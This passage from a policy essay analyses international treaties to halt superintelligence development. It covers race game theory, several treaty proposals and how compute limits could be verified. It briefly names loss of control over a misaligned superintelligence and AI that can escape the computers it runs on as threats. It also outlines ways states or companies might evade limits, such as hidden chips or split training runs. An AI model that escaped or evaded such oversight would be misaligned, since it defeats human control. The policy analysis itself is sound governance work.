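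The exact amount of time gained by a unilateral pause matters less than it seems, because the conclusion also depends on how long alignment will take. Someone who expects alignment to take decades would find such a pause inadequate whether it gained six months or eighteen. But someone who thinks a year of careful work would be enough might be satisfied with eighteen months and see no need for a treaty.

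Critics of a moratorium also warn that if the United States stopped alone, it would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites one such warning, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The commentary noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a good objection to an American pause, but not to an agreement that also binds China. It supports the second premise of the case for such an agreement.

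### A game between two states

An invented game shows when states would need an agreement and what the agreement would have to do. Two states each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both race, neither gains an edge, and each gets 1. If there is a catastrophe, each state gets −8 instead, even if it restrained itself.

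In the low-risk version, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent with one racer and 10 per cent with two. A lone racer's expected payoff is therefore 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.5. In the high-risk version, the chances are 15 and 30 per cent. The table gives the expected payoffs.

| What the states do | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races | Racer 1.5, other −1.35 | Racer 0.5, other −2.05 |
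| Both race | 0.1 each | −1.7 each |

At low risk, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 1.5 instead of 1 against a state that holds back, and 0.1 instead of −1.35 against one that races. Both therefore race and get 0.1, although each would have got 1 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each state would gain 0.5 by cheating even if it were certain that the other was complying. An agreement needs enforcement, with an expected penalty greater than the gain from cheating. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 1.

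At high risk, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (a payoff of 1 against 0.5), while one that expects a race does better by racing (−1.7 against −2.05). This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Once both states are holding back, neither gains by cheating, so the agreement mainly has to assure each that the other is complying. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 41 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

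The race becomes a trust dilemma when a lone racer would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Winning alone adds 1 to what mutual restraint offers, while catastrophe takes away 9, so racing alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of 1/(1 + 9). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general rule. A 10 per cent risk is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to people such as the commentator Hunter Ash, whom it quotes as writing that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button".

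If a second racer always doubles the danger, restraint becomes the best choice against any rival once a lone racer's risk passes about 18 per cent. Governments that understood the risk would then hold back without a treaty. But if the second racer adds no danger, a state facing a determined rival can't reduce the risk by holding back, and it does better by racing no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar result from a more elaborate model, in which the players race regardless of the size of the disaster. The need for a treaty therefore depends heavily on whether a rival's entry makes the race more dangerous, for example by pushing the leader to cut corners.

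States may also disagree about the risk. If one government believes the low-risk figures, it races whatever its rival does. The rival then does better by racing too, even if it believes the high-risk figures. An agreement that relies on assurance therefore works only if the less worried government is worried enough to hold back when its rival does.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. It starts from the premises of those who favor racing, so its argument applies only to people who accept those premises.

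Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing rests mainly on the premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large and sudden enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. This may be false. If AI spreads gradually, there is no decisive advantage to race for, but their argument against racing also fails, and states may go on competing for ordinary economic and military gains. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that American policy was aimed mostly at a general technological lead, so their argument didn't apply to most of the competition already under way.

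They also assume that governments are well informed, behave rationally and put their own survival first. But governments may overrate their ability to control the system or doubt that such a system is possible. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians also want to win their own contests, such as the next election, and that this can lead them to make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

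Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these two premises. The first is war, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack a rival's project before it is finished. It might hold back if it were unaware of the danger, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might also hold back if the project were secret, but a project of this size is hard to hide. If it held back because it expected to win the race itself, the race would be too close for the leader to spare time for safety. Spying doesn't remove the problem, because stealing the results would shrink the lead, and a power that couldn't steal them would have more reason to attack.

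The weak point is that attacking American data centres could bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that a limited attack, perhaps by cyber or conventional means, might look less dangerous than waiting. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the players didn't face real retaliation.

Loss of control is the next danger. A system able to defeat every army would be the worst possible system to lose control of, and the sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop safeguards. The severity of this danger follows from the main premise, but its probability is less certain. If AI systems speed up AI research, they may also speed up alignment research, though Scher and colleagues consider it irresponsible to rely entirely on that.

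Finally, the few people in charge of a superintelligence could seize power at home, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. A president who values checks on power should find this argument strong. It won't persuade a leader who expects to be the one in charge, and it will do little to persuade the Chinese government, which isn't trying to preserve liberal democracy.

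Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, so moderately good verification would be enough and enforcement would rarely be necessary. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, reading the payoffs in the order their text requires. With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will.

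That low figure depends on how bad it is to be left behind. Katzke and Futerman's main premise is that the state without superintelligence is at the other's mercy, so its payoff is surely much worse than 0. If the payoff were −50, a state would need to be 86 per cent confident. Fear of losing can therefore make verification much more demanding than they suggest, though it doesn't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

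### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how competition erodes safety. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

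Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than seeing a rival win. But lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster by ε/n, since the team would have won one time in n anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, unless the teams are already at full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster from these formulas for μ = 1.

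| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any abilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These numbers depend on four assumptions:

- **The first AI is decisive.** If a runner-up can recover, there is less reason to take risks to come first.
- **Safety costs speed, one for one.** If safe systems are also more useful, for instance because they follow instructions more reliably, a careful team needn't fall behind.
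- **Disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity.** A team that feared extinction more than defeat would take greater care.
- **Teams choose once and make no deals.** Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest merging projects, building trust and agreeing on safety.

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption about enmity and let catastrophe be far worse than defeat. In their model, two states either pause or race, and a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1 in their notation), their formulas imply that both race when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those two thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to.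 If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning when there is no catastrophe, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits of AI would make a pause easier to sustain.

The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both behaved alike, it prefers a mutual pause to racing alone even if it assigns no harm to catastrophe, because it is likely to win anyway. The follower agrees only if it considers catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If China is behind, a treaty depends especially on how seriously Beijing takes the risk.

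The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of expert opinion, not from measurement. In the model, each state decides only once, but real governments can watch each other and respond.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model that continuing contest, though between two profit-seeking firms. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a catastrophe can occur that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety when it is high. At risk levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself.

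Suppose, as a rough illustration, that joint racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and that safety advances at half that speed. The firms are then better off pacing together only if racing carries an effective risk of catastrophe above 5 per cent a year. Because that is an enormous risk for everyone else, firms that count only their own profits may race well past the point at which the public would want them to stop. This gives governments a reason to step in even where companies could restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

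The RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is less useful for judging a moratorium, because it assumes that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence. It compares faster and slower routes to the technology and leaves out the option of not building it. In the model, countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

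The models seem to give conflicting results on whether openness helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because players in the older model can use information only to adjust their one gamble, whereas players in the newer one can use it to respond to a breach. An agreement should therefore reveal whether a state is complying, but as little as possible about how close it is to winning.

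### Alternatives to a treaty

Supporters of keeping a national lead think superintelligence is coming whether or not countries sign a treaty, so democracies should get there first. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve military superiority. Whoever held the lead could also pause for safety work without needing anyone else's agreement.

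Katzke and Futerman illustrate the reasoning with an example. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds it and then either loses control or dominates the world. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build it. But the 20 per cent isn't fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, while an agreement could make them less likely to. In this example, restraint becomes the better choice once an agreement brings the danger from China below 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the most advanced development so that safety could catch up.

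**Deterrence by threat of sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project, through anything from cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Katzke and Futerman treat the prospect of such attacks as a danger of racing, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* it deters states from racing. This deterrence requires no signed agreement and little trust, since each state relies on its own ability to do damage.

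In the low-risk game, a state that raced alone had an expected payoff of 1.5, and a state that held back had an expected payoff of 1. If sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, a one-in-three chance of it removes the advantage of racing. But the attacker has to detect the project in time and be willing to strike a nuclear power. A mistaken attack could also start the war that both sides wanted to avoid, so they might agree on red lines even if the threat of sabotage is deterring them from racing.

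**Domestic regulation.** A legislature can pass a national law without waiting for a rival country. The law applies to developers within its jurisdiction, which in the United States include many of the world's leading ones, and it can apply to foreign companies that want to sell there. Domestic rules also build the inspectorates and reporting systems that a treaty would later need. But if the second premise of the case for a treaty holds, and another country can catch up soon and wants to, a domestic ban only delays the danger. Domestic rules against fraud or unsafe products are still worthwhile in that case.

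**Defensive technology.** The best case for defensive acceleration is that better defences help whether a threat comes from a rival state, a terrorist or an accident, and remain useful if a treaty fails or is never agreed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would have the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it.

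Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to stop. They consider at least one such technology overwhelmingly likely, though this is a judgement rather than a finding. Defences that work against people with AI tools may well fail against a misaligned superintelligence, so anyone who mainly fears loss of control can treat a plan based on such defences only as a supplement.

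### What a treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would have serious downsides, including losses for industry and financial markets, but they consider continuing the race worse.

Verification could leak secrets. An inspector checking a base for banned weapons may see what other weapons are there. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because states must be open enough to prove compliance but not so open that they endanger themselves. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work and states could keep the project's data centres apart from those running military systems. They concede that the problem would be harder to manage if developers could use much less computing power or spread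 training across many sites.

The United States would also give up its lead. Katzke and Futerman reply that a treaty limited to the most advanced general-purpose systems would leave the country free to compete in other technologies. That reply works better for a narrow treaty than for a strict halt. Under a fixed limit on capability, countries that are behind can keep advancing until they reach the limit, while the leader cannot advance.

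A treaty could concentrate power at home as well. Governments would gather AI chips in monitored facilities and keep track of researchers, and a future government might abuse both powers. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. Their argument is convincing if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, people would live under the surveillance for years for little protection. Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics, who worry that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established AI companies.

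A halt would also delay the benefits that stronger AI might bring. Scher and colleagues would keep existing systems in use and allow safe, specialised ones such as self-driving cars, but their halt could last decades. The two-state game didn't include these lost benefits, because both states got 1 from a safe race and 1 from restraint. Suppose that new medicines and economic growth add 2 to the payoff of every racing state that avoids catastrophe. At low risk, mutual racing is then worth 1.9 to each state and mutual restraint only 1, so neither government has any reason to sign. At high risk, both still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (1 against −0.3), but a state that races alone now expects 2.2, which is more than it gets from mutual restraint. This turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs penalties as well as assurance.

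## Specifying the agreement precisely enough to plan from

"A treaty on AI" is too vague a goal to work back from, because one already exists. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how powerful an AI system anyone may train. A planner who set this goal in order to prevent superintelligence would have met it and still have almost all the work left to do.

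The terms of an agreement determine what has to come before it. A cap on training compute requires a way to find and count chips, while a ban on certain research requires a way to know what thousands of researchers are working on. If only the United States and China have to sign, the planner has to persuade two governments. If every country has to sign, the planner also needs incentives or threats to bring in the rest. A usable specification therefore covers at least what the agreement limits, who joins, who decides and when it ends.

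### Participation, depth and compliance

An agreement's effectiveness depends on participation (how many of the states that matter join), depth (how much the obligations change what members would otherwise do) and compliance (how fully members keep their promises). If every government promised never to allow a training run above 10^30 FLOP, participation and compliance would be perfect for now, but nothing would change, because nobody can yet carry out a run that large.

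For many problems, an agreement's effect can be estimated by multiplying participation, the size of the promised cut and compliance. Suppose countries responsible for 80 per cent of a pollutant promise to halve their emissions and deliver 90 per cent of the promised cut. Emissions fall by 36 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9), which is well worth having. An AI agreement with the same figures might be worthless if a single developer outside it could cause the catastrophe, because the least restrained capable developer would then matter more than the average. Scher and colleagues make this point about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea left. For superintelligence, Scher and colleagues would count even one such exception as a failure. Someone who mainly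 fears a reckless race between the two leading countries can accept a less complete agreement.

The economist Scott Barrett has explained why broad treaties are often shallow. There is no world government to make states join or stay, so a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a simple version of his model, each of 100 identical countries can cut its pollution. A country that cuts bears a cost of c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. Members cut only if they gain from it as a group, which requires the number of members times b to exceed c.

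If c is 2.5b, three members are enough. None of them leaves, because the other two would then stop cutting. No fourth country joins, because cutting would cost it 2.5b and bring it an extra benefit of only b. Only three countries cut, although each country would gain 97.5b if all 100 did. In this model, nearly all countries join only when there is little to gain. If c is 98.5b, for example, the treaty needs 99 members, but each gains only 0.5b from it.

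The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, avoided this trap partly because its members changed the payoffs by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out. Cheap substitutes also helped. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the treaty now requires them to phase out the main chemicals, not just cut them. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable trade penalty. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

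Scholefield and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and others which found that treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. They also describe a proposal by Trager and others that would apply this to AI. An international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

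### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a halt is the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It has 15 articles, with notes on the reasoning and precedents. They call its numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

Members promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and not to let anyone in their territory build it. Since nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, members also limit the steps towards it:

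- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits must first show inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.

The first limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the draft would allow. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. People could keep using them, partly because nobody can withdraw a model that its developer has released for anyone to download. But apart from exempt specialised systems, nobody could train a new model above the limit or change an existing one very much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to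 leave a margin for error. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

An executive council oversees the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It appoints the head of a technical body, who can change a training limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council acts only by consensus, so either country can block its decisions. This should make the agreement easier for both to sign, but it weakens the checks on the two countries that matter most. Inspectors need the council's unanimous approval to visit a suspected secret site, so the country under suspicion can block the visit. The draft leaves both countries free to gather their own intelligence and act on it.

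*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another version of the draft, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits, but its council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the other parties help to elect. A majority can order an inspection, so a suspected violator can't block it alone. But smaller states could outvote the United States and China together, which neither is likely to accept. Negotiators may have to accept less compliance to get the participation they need.

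Countries could evade the limits on training by hiding their chips, so Scher and colleagues' agreement gives members 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Private owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Members also track new chips from the factory onwards, and the council can cap yearly production.

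Members normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. This puts countries that stay out at a disadvantage, as the ozone treaty does. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its disputed status complicates signing. Scher and colleagues suggest that it pledge to follow the rules, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Members also restrict research that could make the limits useless. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

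Enforcement starts with measures such as trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country outside the agreement. The attacker must say what it is targeting and stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise in advance not to treat a measured strike as aggression, though a nuclear power might retaliate anyway.

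The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have years of success behind them, experts agree that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. If it then tries to build superintelligence, it can still be a target. Scher and colleagues concede that these conditions go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. Without these conditions, a government could use membership to build up a chip industry and then leave.

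### Four other proposals

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers who exceed a compute threshold would have to let AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, examine a model during development. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military projects too. It includes no general ban and no exception for an international research institute.

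The institutes choose the threshold and can revise it as evidence comes in. The treaty's depth therefore depends on what they consider unacceptable, which their tests can't settle. The UK institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. American and Chinese institutes could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same results, so the treaty needs a rule for resolving such disagreements. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a model is safe before continuing.

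Oliver Guest's *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) examines how feasible a possible agreement called CHARTS, or "Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards", would be. According to a later report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, members would prohibit large training runs that are likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI, check on each other extensively, and keep AI hardware from non-members. They would judge a run by indirect signs of danger, such as its training compute or its use of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Checking for reinforcement learning could catch a dangerous run that stayed below a compute threshold, but it would also catch harmless runs, since developers use the method for many purposes.

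*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and others for the campaign group ControlAI, starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The plan would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the computers they run on, and require developers to show that their models are predictable and stay within set bounds. Models above a certain size would need a licence. Independent national regulators would enforce the rules and could stop training runs or dissolve companies. Later phases deal with international stability and the safe development of more powerful AI.

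*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) takes a more gradual route. A framework convention sets out shared aims and procedures, and separate protocols add specific duties. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a safety protocol with rules that depend on risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, while higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk until there were sufficient safety measures.

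Countries can sign the convention before they have settled the hardest questions. They did this to protect the ozone layer, where a general convention in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. But a convention can remain broad and shallow for decades, which would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who joins | Who decides | When it ends |
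|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters, some research | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | A US-China council, with a veto for each | No fixed date; when superintelligence can be developed safely |
| Conditional AI safety treaty, 2025 | Models above a threshold whose risk is unacceptable | Must include the United States and China | AI safety institutes; governments enforce | No fixed date; pauses apply to particular models |
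| CHARTS, 2023 | Large training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned AI | The United States, its allies and China | Not settled in its main features | Not settled in its main features |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | The most powerful models, self-improving AI, AI that can escape | Countries worldwide | National regulators, under an international treaty | The first phase lasts 20 years |
| CIGI framework convention, 2024 | AI in proportion to its risk, with a ban on the extreme tier | A core group first, eventually every country | A political council, with scientific advisers and an agency | The ban lasts until there are sufficient safety measures |

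A planner who works back from MIRI's draft needs two governments willing to give up part of their AI industries' future growth. One who works back from the conditional treaty needs institutes that both governments trust and tests that can persuade them to stop a valuable project. The conditional treaty requires less of governments at signing, but it could lead to the same dispute later, when a company has already spent billions on the model.

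### How a fixed threshold loses its force

Proposed compute thresholds for international agreements range from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI), a factor of 10,000, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Any fixed threshold will grow weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If this continues, three years from now 10^24 FLOP will achieve as much as 27 times that amount does today (3^3). If the compute needed instead fell to a sixth each year, it would achieve as much as 216 times that amount (6^3).

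The table shows what a run at the limit would be worth in today's terms, and how low the limit would have to fall to keep ability constant.

| Years after signing | Worth of 10^24 FLOP at 3x a year | Limit needed at 3x | Worth of 10^24 FLOP at 6x a year | Limit needed at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
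| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After three years at the slower rate, a legal training run would be equivalent to one using more than 10^25 FLOP today, the level above which EU law treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Each tenfold reduction in the starting limit would delay this by only about 2.1 years at 3x and 1.3 years at 6x. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

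One reply is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Miotti and Wasil would have members review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about thresholds in general, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Developers would be barred from training models that had been legal the year before, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. If training methods became 3x more efficient each year, the ban threshold in MIRI's draft would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s could reach that total in about a week, and the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored.

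Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers if the limit eventually reached them, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.

Politics could also keep the limit from falling. In the draft agreement, a lasting reduction needs the consent of both the United States and China, so if they disagree, the limit stays where it is and grows weaker every year as methods improve. Negotiators could instead write in an automatic yearly reduction and require consensus to stop it. But if the limit then fell faster than methods improved, it could ban harmless work.

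Scher and colleagues' other reply is to restrict the research itself. If restrictions slowed progress from 3x to 1.5x a year, then after three years 10^24 FLOP could do what takes about 3.4 times as much compute now, instead of 27 times. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish banned research. In the United States, this would revive an old dispute over nuclear secrets that the courts have never settled, about whether the government may treat privately discovered information as secret from the moment it is discovered.

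The number of people affected by research limits depends on how widely the limits apply. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A few people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to detect. Officials would also have to decide when a better method for a medical model counts as a better method for general AI, and cautious researchers might avoid useful work that is close to what is banned. Research limits are probably still necessary for a halt meant to last decades. For a pause of two or three years, negotiators might do better to set a low threshold and not restrict research.

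Neither reply covers the computing power used to run a finished model. A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each one, and that compute doesn't count towards a training limit. Scher and colleagues left people largely free to run existing models because those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement dates from August 2025, so negotiators would have to test it again with current models. If AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, which would be much more intrusive. Limiting models' abilities directly would avoid the erosion problem, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

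### Testing *A Narrow Path* against Chinese politics

An agreement can be precise about compute and still assume too much about the governments that have to enforce it. A red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for ways a plan could fail, examined the first phase of ControlAI's plan from the perspective of Chinese politics and described four points of failure.

In the exercise, the regulators' independence is the first part of the plan to fail. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators who can shut down projects free of political interference, but Chinese regulators answer to the party and the state and face pressure from companies and local officials. They might first under-report one training run or accept one rigged test. After enough small concessions, a company could be on its way to superintelligence while the regulator ignored it or helped. The suggested remedy is to ask for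 competence and verifiable results instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with domestic regulators inside party-led ministries and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Local government is the next weak point. Local officials gain from growth and prestige, so they may protect a successful AI company from Beijing's inspectors. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI agreement could likewise require central inspections and offer local officials equipment and training, which would also let outsiders see what those officials were doing.

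Companies might also evade the rules without any official's help. A developer could train several models that each fall below the licensing threshold, then combine them into a more capable system. Reviewers who relied on the company's own paperwork might miss this. A plan that counts only individual training runs would allow this in any country, although according to the exercise, weak internal oversight makes it more likely in China.

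Finally, the national government may stop wanting the agreement. China has a reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, but that reason weakens as its own chip industry improves. The exercise treats this as probably the biggest obstacle and criticizes *A Narrow Path* for addressing defection by states only in its second phase. The exercise recommends building in penalties and rewards from the beginning. For example, states that defect could face trade restrictions, while those that comply could get access to advanced chips and a share of AI's economic benefits.

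The four failures are scenarios from a short policy exercise, so they don't show how likely each one is. Several could happen in the United States too, where AI companies are rich and politically influential. A country that makes its own chips also has less to lose by leaving the agreement. The exercise suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle.

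MIRI's draft avoids part of the first problem by putting foreign inspectors inside the data centres instead of relying only on national regulators. But it still needs a domestic agency in each country to police research, and that agency would face much the same pressures as the regulators in *A Narrow Path*.

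## Working back to the technical means of verification

An agreement that limits large training runs depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is training a prohibited model. Working back from that requirement gives a list of what inspectors and engineers must be able to do for the limit to be effective.

Shavit (2023) wrote an early and influential version of the list in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* His scheme needs a directory of who owns every AI chip, a record on each chip of what it has been doing, and a way to match that record to the owner's account of a training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) generalised this into a tree of conditions in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not been formally peer reviewed.

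### The dependency tree

In the version below, every numbered condition has to hold. The methods listed under a condition are alternatives, at least in principle. "Declared" means reported confidentially by the owner to the verifier, which may be another government or an international agency.

1. **The declared work is what the chips really did.**
   - Inspectors re-run samples of it
   - The chips keep tamper-resistant records
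   - Separate devices monitor the data passing between chips
   - Inspectors read the code
2. **The declared work is within the rules.**
   - Inspectors test the models, data and code
   - Software both sides have approved runs the tests and reports only the result
3. **The declared chips did nothing else.**
   - The declared work accounts for nearly all the chips' time
   - The wiring between chips makes a large training run impractical
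4. **Nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips.**
   - Officials track chips from the factory onwards
   - Chips refuse to run prohibited work wherever they are
   - Intelligence agencies or whistleblowers find the hidden sites
5. **The checks don't give away secrets.**
   - The tests take place in a data centre that both sides have secured
   - Inspectors see secrets but can't pass them on

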